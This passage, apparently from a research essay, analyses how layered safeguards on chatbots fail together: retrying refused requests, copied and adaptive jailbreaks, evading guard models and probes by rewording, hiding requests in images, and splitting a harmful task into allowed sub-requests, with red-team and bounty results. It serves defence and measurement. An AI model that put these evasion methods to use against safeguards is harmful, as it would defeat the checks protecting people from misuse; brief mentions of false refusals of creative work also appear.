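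Other studies don't fill the gap. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found in real chat logs that some students reworded a refused request while others left, but ChatGPT had refused because it couldn't do the task. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 599 people use a chatbot that refused often, rarely or never, and measured their satisfaction, not whether they would try again.

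*Moderator* (2024) tested how far persistence gets people who try to produce forbidden images with image generators. Its 32 participants weren't told the moderation policy and were paid extra for success. Everyone succeeded quickly without moderation. With it, 65% failed within 15 attempts, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts as without it. If every attempt had the same chance, a success rate of 35% in 15 attempts would imply a q of about 2.8%. However, the participants may have improved as they went along. Their incentive to continue also differed from that of the student with the doctor's note, who wants to avoid an exam rather than earn a bonus.

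### What offsets persistence

A rate limit caps the number of requests, N, but only a low cap affects casual misusers. A limit of 100 requests a day makes no difference to someone who gives up after ten.

Account suspension works better because the risk grows with every blocked try. If the service suspends an account with probability d after each blocked try, someone who never gives up succeeds with probability:

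chance of ever succeeding = q / (q + d − qd)

If d is 10%, the person's chance of eventually succeeding is 9.2% when q is 1% and 53% when q is 10%. Without suspensions, the person would eventually succeed in both cases. With them, a person who never stops trying is somewhat less likely to succeed than one who gets ten fresh tries. The formula assumes that the person can't open another account.

Developers ban accounts on a large scale. Anthropic (2025) reports banning 690,000 accounts and receiving 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign about account bans, quotes Anthropic's figures for the second half as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and about 1,700 reversals. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using both automatic detection and user reports. None of these figures shows how many people lost their accounts for retrying,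 or after how many tries, so a developer would have to estimate d from its own records.

A safeguard can also evaluate several tries together. One request for a doctor's note for a school play looks harmless, but six differently worded requests for it from the same account within ten minutes look suspicious. Because this kind of detection uses persistence as evidence, its misses should overlap less with those of layers that check only one message at a time.

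A service that suspended accounts after three blocked requests would punish honest people who retry after its own false refusals. The novelist in Grosse and Ebert's survey and the testers whose creative tasks Claude Fable 5 kept refusing would both have had a series of requests blocked. Having a person review each account before suspending it would reduce this risk.

### Copied attacks

All of this assumes that the misuser writes the requests. If the student instead copies a ready-made attack from the internet, the relevant miss rates for estimating risk are those for determined attackers, because the text was designed to defeat the safeguards even if the student knows nothing about them.

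A small share of users who copy attacks can account for most of the average success rate. If 95% of casual misusers write their own requests and have a q of 1%, while 5% copy an attack that works half the time, the average success rate on a single try rises from 1% to about 3.5%. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) includes copying in its simulated traffic. Its novice users choose a published attack with probability proportional to the attack's net votes on a sharing site, and its experienced users choose whatever is attracting votes that day.

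Copying also links the outcomes of different people. When hundreds of people send nearly the same text, it gets past the safeguards for either most of them or hardly any. A developer may see almost no harmful answers for months, then a great many in a few days until an update blocks the attack.

Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if someone published a jailbreak that made the assistant behave as if it had no safeguards. They assume that the publication doesn't change how often people attempt misuse. The developer who expects 50,000 harmful requests a year receives about 137 a day. If every sender used the published attack and it always worked, a week's delay in blocking it would produce about 960 harmful answers, nearly the whole year's limit of 1,000. The assumption that attempts stay constant is probably optimistic, since news of a working attack would attract people who had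 given up or never tried. The developer would then have less than a week to block the attack before reaching the limit.

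## Determined attackers who adapt to the safeguards

Casual misusers copy attacks that others write. The fraud gang with its fake bank emails has good reason to write them, because it can reuse any version that works until the developer blocks it. Experts who try to defeat safeguards have often succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But for some models, the search now takes them longer.

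### The attacker chooses the inputs

An incidental user sends a hard request only by chance, whereas an attacker looks for gaps in the safeguards. All of the attacker's requests may therefore be of a kind that is rare in ordinary traffic.

In the first example of the difficulty model, two layers each missed half of 100 hard requests and 1% of 900 easy ones. Suppose an attacker works out what makes a request hard and sends only that kind.

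| | Ordinary mix | Hard requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer misses | 5.9% | 50% |
| Both layers miss | 2.5% | 25% |
| φ | 0.39 | 0 |

An analyst who measured a 5.9% miss rate on ordinary traffic and assumed worst-case dependence would put the joint miss rate at 5.9% at most, but the attacker gets 25% of requests through. Assuming worst-case dependence can't correct individual miss rates that were measured on the wrong population.

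Attackers can also change how much the layers' failures overlap. In the second example, a list of forbidden phrases and a language model tended to miss different requests, and only about one request in 1,000 got past both. An attacker who learns both weaknesses can write requests that combine them. If each layer misses half of these requests, independently of the other, a quarter get past both. Tests on ordinary traffic would not have revealed this, because almost nobody combines the two weaknesses by accident.

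Yang's rule layer and AI judges missed test actions nearly independently, but this result has the same limitation, because nobody adapted the actions to the layers. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them. Yang also warns that layers that count as nearly two equivalent layers still give no protection against an attack aimed at what both miss.

### Can probability describe an opponent?

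Engineers developed the difficulty model to describe accidental failures. Many security specialists doubted that probabilities could describe people who act on purpose. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) tried to answer this objection in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*.

Littlewood and Strigini separate how a failure comes about from what the system's owner can predict. A software bug is deterministic, since the same input in the same conditions triggers it every time. Engineers still give programs a probability of failure because they don't know which inputs will arrive. Similarly, an attacker may plan every step, but the owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come or what it will look like. Many such events happen only once, so Littlewood and Strigini treat probability as a strength of belief rather than a long-run frequency.

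They then applied Littlewood and Miller's formula to intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for break-ins. An owner who can afford two should not automatically buy the two best, because both may miss the same attacks. It helps to measure each system separately for each type of attack:

joint miss rate = Σ wᵢ(aᵢbᵢ + covᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ × min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of attacks of type i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two systems' miss rates for that type, and covᵢ is the covariance between their difficulties within that type. If the types are narrow enough that every attack within a type is equally hard for one of the systems to catch, covᵢ is zero. The right-hand side is the worst-case bound, calculated for each type and then averaged across types.

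Suppose half of all attacks on a chatbot are of type 1 and half of type 2.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier misses | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Output classifier misses | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Highest possible joint miss rate | 2% | 5% | 3.5% |

An analyst with only the averages would have to put the upper bound at 17.5%. Measuring by type lowers it to 3.5% without assuming independence, because each classifier is strong where the other is weak.

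The first weakness is that the formula uses fixed weights for the mix of attacks, although Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that this mix is "under the control of attackers". If all attackers switch to type 2, the bound rises from 3.5% to 5%. An analyst can allow for this by ignoring the weights and using the highest bound for any attack type, which is 5% here.

It is harder to allow for new types of attack, or for attackers who get better at an old one. The request that combines two weaknesses would be a third type, which the table doesn't cover. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that once intruders find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone repairs it. A miss rate from before the discovery is then useless. They thought forecasts might work for vandalism by large crowds, but expected statistics to be of almost no help with a single attack by a hostile government.

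Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, are more critical. Attackers do their own research before they act, so they may know things that the defender's probabilities leave out. One of the paper's invented examples has two kinds of attack and two kinds of attacker.

| | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
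| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works about twice as often as attack A for both groups, but a defender who sees only the last row will think A is four times as likely to succeed and will spend the budget on stopping it. Better defences against A would push skilled attackers towards B, which nearly always works for them. A chatbot developer whose logs mix amateurs with experts could make the same mistake and strengthen the wrong layer.

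Brown and Cox still use probabilities, but they recommend considering every set the attacker might plausibly act on and choosing the defence that does best in the worst of those cases. Their objection to fixed weights seems right for chatbots, because trying out an attack takes little effort and a persistent attacker soon learns which type works. Littlewood and Strigini's advice to measure miss rates by type still holds, and Brown and Cox's example is a good argument for it.

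### Seven layers and 100 harmful tasks

Yang looked for earlier measurements of how failures correlate within a stack of safeguards and found only one study, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, who published a later version in August 2026. Their false-refusal results came up earlier, but they designed the study mainly to find out how layers fail together under attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, and then around the more cautious Llama-2, and tried to get each model to carry out 100 harmful tasks from a public test set. The seven were:

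- a filter for improbable text
- a simpler check for odd strings of characters
- two probes, one reading the model's activations at an early stage of processing and the other at a middle stage
- a guard model that reads both requests and answers
- an added instruction that pushes the model towards refusing
- a layer that alters several copies of the request and takes a vote over the results

Two automated attackers searched for wordings that would work. The first recombined ready-made sentences and evaluated a median of 720 candidates per task. The second, a language model that read each reply and rewrote its request, evaluated a median of 24. Both searches accounted for the safeguard in place. The researchers ran each search three times from different random starting points, which gave 300 attempts per layer. An attempt succeeded only if the layer let it through and the model then gave an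 answer that an AI grader judged harmful.

Before looking at overlap, they counted how many prompts each layer blocked. The next table gives the results for four layers around Vicuna.

| Layer | Plain harmful requests | Requests with a fixed attack string | Wordings from the first attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Early probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
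| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

A developer who tested the filter only with the unreadable attack string would have recorded a miss rate of zero. At the same threshold, the filter missed every attack written in fluent sentences. The middle probe caught most plain requests but none of the adapted ones, because the attacker's wording moved the probe's scores into the range of harmless prompts.

### The same tasks, with a different prompt for each layer

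The study's first measure of overlap is whether an attacker can get past each layer on the same tasks, using prompts written for that layer. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65, which looks like a lot of shared weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the first attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguard. The lists of successful tasks from two such runs had an average φ of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of layers were above that average, the highest by 0.026, and the uncertainty interval around a single pair's φ was typically 0.34 wide. They therefore found no evidence that the failures of any two layers were more correlated than the successes of two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard.

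Most of the association arose because some tasks were easy to get Vicuna to do whichever safeguards were in place, and others were hard. Adjusting for how often each task succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average φ by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A second statistical method attributed 83% of the association to task difficulty. Figures for the second attacker were lower but led to the same conclusion, with φ between 0.03 and 0.33 for the pairs and 0.30 for the unprotected model.

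An analyst can't use this experiment to trace the layers' shared failures to a flaw that two particular layers have in common, but that doesn't make the layers independent. The analyst also can't put these φ values into the formula for the joint miss rate, because each layer faced different prompts.

### The same prompt for every layer

For the second measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 100 final prompts from each of eight searches, one for each layer and one for the unprotected model, and gave all 800 to every layer. This measure gives the φ that the formula requires, which ranged from 0.02 to 1.00.

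The pair with a φ of 1.00 was the filter for improbable text and the early probe. Their correlation was perfect because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts and both therefore always produced the unprotected model's result. The researchers noticed that these layers had done nothing only because they had also run the prompts with no safeguard. Four of the seven layers left at least 770 of the 800 answers unchanged, while the guard model blocked 786 prompts.

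A high block rate can overstate how much protection a safeguard adds. The middle probe around Llama-2 blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the results with the probe still had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### Attacking the assembled stack

A real attacker faces all the layers at once, so the third measure is the attacker's success rate against the full stack. The table compares this rate with two figures a developer could get by testing the layers separately. The "predicted" column shows the share of tasks on which the attacker beat every layer when each was tested alone.

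| Stack around Vicuna | Attack succeeds | 95% interval | Predicted | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 1–4% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 51–62% | 47% | 65% |
| Improbable-text filter and odd-string check | 72% | 67–77% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 70–80% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and added instruction | 76% | 71–80% | 67% | 73% |
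| Odd-string check and altered copies | 66% | 60–71% | 59% | 65% |

The prediction was 7 to 10 percentage points too low for every stack without the guard model. A developer with the six-layer stack would have expected a 17-point improvement over the best layer but would have got about 7 points.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but luck in the search could explain much of it. A single run against unprotected Vicuna succeeds on about 74% of tasks. With a φ of 0.62 between runs, two runs both succeed on only about 67%. The same prediction method counts only tasks on which every search succeeded, so it would be 7 points too low even for a model with no safeguard layers.

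The attack's success rates against the six layers individually run from 65% to 75%. Assuming independence and multiplying them gives about 14%, which is much further from the actual 57% than the 65% given by worst-case dependence. But, as with the false refusals, multiplying the rates counts Vicuna's own refusals once per layer. Counting them only once raises the independence estimate to about 62%. Five of the six layers stopped so little beyond what Vicuna itself refused that the choice of dependence assumption hardly matters for them.

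The four pairs did nominally worse than their better layers alone. Each of those best-layer rates lies inside the interval for the pair, so the second layer may still have helped slightly. The six-layer stack around Llama-2 let through 6.3% of attacks and its best layer 5.3%, a difference of three successes in 300 attempts. These results are too uncertain to prove that stacking layers did harm, but they don't support assuming that a stack will always let through no more attacks than its best layer.

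### When the worst case is too optimistic

A more serious problem for worst-case dependence is that the best layer's miss rate depends on the attacker. The next table gives the two attackers' success rates against each layer around Vicuna.

| Layer | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Added instruction | 75% | 7% |
| Each of the other four | 72–75% | 21–24% |
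| No safeguard | 74% | 22% |

With the guard model in place, the second attacker succeeded more than six times as often as the first, despite having a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model detected the first attacker's recombined sentences as an attempted jailbreak, whereas the second attacker rewrote the request until it looked harmless. They add that 81% of the second attacker's attempts failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model made no clear difference against this attacker.

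Suppose a developer combines the guard model with the filter for improbable text, tests both against the first attacker, and assumes worst-case dependence. The bound on the joint miss rate is 3%. With the second attacker's results, it is 19%. The 3% figure is therefore too low to serve as a bound, even though the developer made the most cautious dependence assumption available.

With all seven layers, the bound rises less, from 3% to 7%, because the added instruction happened to be strong against the second attacker. This bound uses Littlewood and Strigini's calculation by type of attack. Taking each layer's worst result from either attacker would instead give 19%, which is safe but higher than necessary if these were the only two attacks. Other attacks exist, and a second attacker with more than 24 candidates per task would probably raise the 7%.

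Even the attack success rate measured on the unprotected model can be too low. When the first attacker targeted Llama-2 directly, it succeeded on 15% of tasks. When it targeted Llama-2 behind the layer that alters copies of the request, it found stronger prompts that the direct search had missed, and 42% of those also worked on the unprotected model.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured how much miss rates rise when an attacker can try again. It compared a fixed set of prompts with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts per task, using 300 harmful tasks and two small models.

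| Protection | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama 3.1, fixed prompts | Llama 3.1, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the user's message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus a check of the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Based on the fixed prompts, the worst-case bound for the reminder and the marking together on Llama 3.1 would be 7%. With ten attempts, the bound rises to 16.3%, and the layer that did worse on the fixed prompts is now the better of the two.

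Much of the rise on Qwen came from trying again rather than from learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 tasks, with the full set of protections in place, the fixed prompts succeeded on 11, an attacker that saw no replies succeeded on 41, and an attacker that read the replies succeeded on 48. The difference between 41 and 48 could be chance. If this holds for other systems, hiding the reasons for a refusal will not slow attackers much. The boundary between casual misusers and determined attackers is also less sharp than their definitions suggest, although few casual misusers have a program that writes new attacks for them.

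Bayoumi and colleagues also report that two input safeguards on Qwen, the marking and the reminder, failed on largely the same tasks, since the reminder failed on 73% of the tasks where the marking failed. But the reminder failed on 60.3% of all tasks, so the figure would be about 60% even if the failures were independent. The overlap is moderate, with a φ of about 0.30.

In an early version of their design, the layers' failures overlapped far more. A classifier first decided which requests were risky enough to need protection. It cleared 116 of the 300 harmful tasks, and those tasks accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. When one layer decides whether the others run, its errors become a common cause of failure for all of them.

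Tests with fixed attacks can also make extra layers look more useful than they are. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a different threat, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads for an innocent user. A stack of four defences let through 0.0% of fixed attacks, and a stack of two let through 0.4%. When the researchers tailored the attacks to each complete stack, both let through 8.0%. The agent with four defences completed 5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 77.5% for the agent with two.

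Many published success rates come from the weaker kind of test. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares 19 attacks and 15 defences, and the combinations it recommends cut attack success by 87% to 97% on average. Luo and Han selected the attacks by how well they worked on models without added defences, and acknowledge that this may leave out attacks aimed at particular defences. A developer could reasonably use such figures to choose between stacks, but not as the miss rates in a worst-case bound for determined attackers.

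### Layers that almost never fail

Alotaibi and Ahmed's numbers come from two small models that were already old in 2026, one set of tasks and two automated attackers. Each attack was a single request rather than a conversation. The AI grader was probably too lenient, since a human reader judged 494 of 618 sampled answers harmful and the automated grading only 402. The reader was one of the two researchers and saw mostly difficult cases. The main finding still holds with the human labels, because no pair's φ exceeded the unprotected model's.

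φ compares patterns of failure, so it is unreliable for a layer that almost never fails, and newer models would make this problem worse. The guard model let through about 1% of attacks when protecting Llama-2, and the correlations between its failures in different runs were −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. Even the unprotected Llama-2 gave unstable results, with a φ between runs of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, no pair of layers had exceeded the unprotected model's φ, which seemed to confirm the result for Vicuna, but the third run showed that the comparison was too noisy to support a conclusion.

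A developer with strong safeguards knows least about how they fail together. If two layers each miss only 1% of prompts, even a modest correlation (φ) between their misses makes joint misses more than twenty times as common as they would be under independence. Yet a test with 300 prompts could easily show no joint misses, whether or not the misses are correlated.

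## What production traffic and red-team tests can measure

Developers have far more data than a 300-prompt test provides. Their services log millions of real requests, and some developers pay outsiders to attack the safeguards hundreds of thousands of times. Neither source gives the joint miss rate directly, because logs don't show which harmful requests got through and paid attackers don't behave like the average user.

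### A month of traffic and 1,736 hours of attacks

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published unusually detailed figures of both kinds. Their final system is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is a cascade like the one described earlier, but its first stage is a probe on the activations of the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

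During December 2025 the system ran in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

The researchers also ran a bounty programme. Participants received eight questions about weapons and tried to find a single technique that would make the model answer all of them. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and the answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The participants found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts.

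Third, on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less strongly correlated than the scores of two external classifiers.

None of these figures is a joint miss rate on production traffic.

### Why a flag rate fits almost any miss rate

The following table shows three situations that would all produce 500 flags in a million exchanges, the 0.05% rate from the shadow run.

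| Harmful exchanges | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 490 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 50% |

If reviewers checked all 500 flagged exchanges, they could fill in the two middle columns. They still wouldn't know how many harmful exchanges the system hadn't flagged.

The flag rate does set an upper limit on false refusals. Even if every flag was a mistake, the system would wrongly refuse only 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic's research summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The two rates are equal only if practically every flag was an error.

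Flag rates also change when the developer changes its policy. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Someone who saw only the number of flags couldn't tell this policy change from a classifier that had begun to miss most harmful requests.

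Developers often learn from other people what their safeguards have missed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, a separate safety classifier, that the Chinese company Sangfor runs for business customers. Sangfor learned about harmful topics the guardrail didn't cover mainly from those customers. A bank, for example, might notice that requests for help with gambling had got through. On a test set drawn mostly from real traffic, the guardrail caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. The researchers also tried a detector for unusual inputs, but it never triggered on two kinds of misinformation because the messages looked like ordinary text.

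### What the second stage of a cascade never receives

Of every million exchanges in the shadow run, the external classifier would have scored about 55,000, and the rest would have passed on the probe's score alone.

Suppose the traffic contains 1,000 harmful exchanges. The probe escalates 900 of them, and the second stage stops 810. A developer who reviews everything the probe escalated will find 900 harmful exchanges, 90 of which got through, and calculate a miss rate of 10%. The true rate is 19%, because the 100 harmful exchanges the probe didn't escalate also got through. The developer also can't tell from this review how many of those 100 the external classifier would have caught, and so can't calculate φ for the two models or judge whether it would be worth running the classifier on all traffic.

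Test sets can have the same gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes a test of how the safeguards handle requests to find security flaws in software. Anthropic sampled these requests from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. Requests that the probes overlooked couldn't enter the sample, so the test can't show what the probes miss.

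A developer can reduce this problem by also sending a small random share of the unescalated traffic to the second stage. If that share is 1%, the external classifier would score 9,450 more exchanges per million, an increase of about 17%. In the example, this sample would contain only about one of the 100 harmful exchanges that the probe missed, so the developer would need many millions of exchanges for a useful estimate.

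### What a red-team campaign counts

The published figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't give a miss rate of 0.0005%, because the vulnerability is a technique that worked on at least six questions, while an attempt is a single query. The figure would be the same if another hundred attempts had each produced one harmful answer.

Cunningham and colleagues counted queries as attempts only if they came from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, in order to exclude people who used the free access for other purposes. This rule would also exclude anyone skilled enough to avoid the classifiers nearly every time.

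The researchers compared four systems in this way:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

These counts are small. If the last system were as weak as the first, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as weak as the cascade without a probe, that chance would be 48%. The last two systems may therefore be equally strong. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but people build on what they have already tried. The researchers also raised the top reward and replaced half of the questions before testing the two cascades.

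The result also depends on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade that had no probe, but experts outside the programme found some with automated tools and a lot of effort.

The most useful figure for a safety case may be the 30 hours it took to find the one vulnerability in the final system. To estimate risk from this, a developer would also have to know how many real attackers would spend that long and how many people would copy the result. A red-team campaign can't provide either number.

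### Lower correlation doesn't have to mean fewer shared misses

The comparison between the probe and the external classifier used a rank correlation, which measures how closely two classifiers agree when ranking exchanges from least to most suspicious, while φ depends only on which exchanges fall below each classifier's threshold.

Rank correlation and the overlap in misses can differ widely. Suppose two classifiers score 1,000 attacks for suspiciousness, and each misses the ten it scores lowest. If they miss the same ten but rank the other 990 in unrelated orders, the rank correlation is only about 0.03. If their rankings are identical except that the lowest ten and the next ten are swapped, the rank correlation is above 0.999, but they have no misses in common.

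Real classifiers are unlikely to be this extreme, and Cunningham and colleagues have better evidence that the probe helps. When they averaged its scores with the external classifier's, fewer attacks got through than with either alone, and fewer than with two external classifiers combined. That is a good reason to pair a probe with a classifier. However, the result doesn't measure performance on production traffic, because all 7,000 exchanges came from people trying to extract information about weapons. Those people also hadn't adapted their attacks to the combination.

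### Which layer gets the credit

When a service refuses a request, either the guardrail or the model itself may have stopped it. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted the two kinds of refusal separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They placed WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open models that also accept images. Every WildGuard block produces the same message, so the researchers could count the blocks exactly. An AI judge then counted the models' own refusals among the remaining responses.

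| What WildGuard could read (100 harmful requests per test) | WildGuard blocks | Model refuses | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guardrail and the models were the same throughout. An attacker can produce the top-row case just by putting the request in an image. The bottom-row case can't occur in live use, because no attacker sends the plain request along with the disguised one. But it can easily occur in a test, because a widely used set of image attacks stores both versions side by side without marking which is which.

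The total number of refusals can hide these differences. When the requests were in images, one model refused 91 of 100 behind a text-only guardrail, which blocked none of them, and all 100 behind a guardrail that also reads images, which blocked 99.

Even a correct split doesn't show how much the layers overlap. The model never answers a request that the guardrail blocks, so nobody finds out whether the model would have refused it. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of the disguised requests but lowered the attack success rate by only 9 to 20 percentage points. Between a third and two thirds of its blocks therefore seem to have stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked. If the model had decided first, many of the others would have counted as its refusals.

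### The autumn 2026 system cards

Developers have since published newer figures, but they are of the same two kinds. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports three outside tests of the cybersecurity safeguards. In one, the testing company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. In another, Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try 200 queries. Two produced useful information, both on topics that serve defenders as well as attackers.

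Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on known software flaws, and never got a working one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into small requests that the policy allows, such as fixing a flaw and writing a test for the fix. Four of these sessions ended with a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing steps, though Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. Because each request was within policy, a joint miss rate measured per request would leave these sessions out.

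The same system card reports results for the model without its classifiers. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, or 99.53% with the instructions it receives on Anthropic's own chat site. The 5.33% miss rate without those instructions can't be combined with the classifiers' results under a dependence assumption, because the bounds apply only to rates measured on the same requests. The model's figure comes from requests in 16 policy areas, including drugs and eating disorders, while the classifiers' results concern cybersecurity. The 5.33% also reflects a deliberately strict standard, which counts answers that discouraged drug use but gave some practical detail as misses.

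Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. There could still be many less severe ones, because a critical jailbreak would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, effective on many tasks and very helpful to the attacker.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to "challenging requests drawn from production" and from human red-teaming. Challenging requests probably get past safeguards more often than ordinary ones, but such a collection can't include harmful requests that nobody noticed. According to the model's system card, OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier tests, which is useful for confirming that known vulnerabilities have been fixed. In a similar check, a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases,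 according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

No developer seems to have published how often all its layers miss the same harmful request in a random sample of production traffic.

### How to measure joint misses

*Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems* (Algaith, Elia and colleagues, 2017) used a suitable design to compare nine configurations of four programs that detect attacks on websites. Every configuration inspected the same traffic, and the researchers knew which inputs were attacks because they had generated them, so they could count the joint results for all 36 pairs of configurations.

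The results were also reported separately for each of the three websites' applications. One program caught 12% of the attacks on the first, 63% on the second and all of them on the third, differences that an average would have hidden.

For a chatbot, the procedure would be:

1. Draw a random sample of requests from all traffic, before any layer acts on them.
2. Run every layer on every request, whatever the other layers decide. For the output classifier, generate the answers with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and never send those answers to users.
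3. Have someone label the requests without seeing the layers' verdicts.
4. Divide the harmful requests by population, and count how many in each group got past every layer.

Labelling is the hardest step. An AI grader with the same weaknesses as the layers would mark their joint misses as harmless, so the result would not count them. Human reviewers would be more independent, but they would have to read users' private conversations. They also disagree about borderline requests, so the developer should calculate the rate under both a strict and a lenient reading of the policy.

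The developer can use behaviour as a rough guide for sorting senders into populations. Someone who rewords a refused request five times is probably a casual misuser, and a request that matches a published jailbreak belongs with those from determined attackers.

The developer should also compare the results with what the live service did. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks. A bug that stops the service from passing text to its classifiers disables several layers at once, and testing the classifiers on their own wouldn't reveal it.

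### How many requests it takes

If the joint miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n harmful requests is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. A developer who finds no joint miss in n harmful requests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Joint miss rate to rule out | Harmful requests with no joint miss | Random requests, if one in 1,000 is harmful |
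|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 150,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 30 million |

A single joint miss would raise the 30,000 to about 47,000. These numbers also hold only if the requests are independent. If a few accounts sent most of the requests, or many people copied the same text, the developer would need more of them.

The developer who expects 50,000 harmful requests a year and can tolerate 1,000 harmful answers, a rate of 2%, needs only the top row. However, with a sample of 150 harmful requests, even one joint miss would prevent the developer from concluding that the rate is below 2%. If the true rate were 1%, there would be a 78% chance of at least one joint miss. A sample of 1,000 harmful requests is more practical, because even with ten joint misses the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.7%.

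Labelling becomes almost impossible for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Ferrao and colleagues' students needed 57 seconds per prompt. At that rate, labelling 30 million requests would take about 475,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work.

Labeling every request that some layer flagged, plus a random 30,000 of those that passed every layer, takes less work than labeling all the traffic but only loosely bounds the joint miss rate. Even if none of those 30,000 is harmful, up to 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged requests could be, or 3,000 joint misses in 30 million requests. Since those 30 million contain only about 30,000 harmful requests, the developer could rule out a joint miss rate above roughly 10%, but not one of 1% or 0.1%.

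Each population also needs its own sample. If determined attackers send 1% of harmful requests, a developer would have to sample 3 billion requests at random to collect 30,000 of theirs, and by then their methods would have changed. Random sampling therefore works best for incidental users, and for casual misusers if there are enough of them. A developer will learn more about determined attackers from a red-team campaign in which every layer scores every attempt, including those another layer has already blocked.

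### Estimating the misses nobody saw

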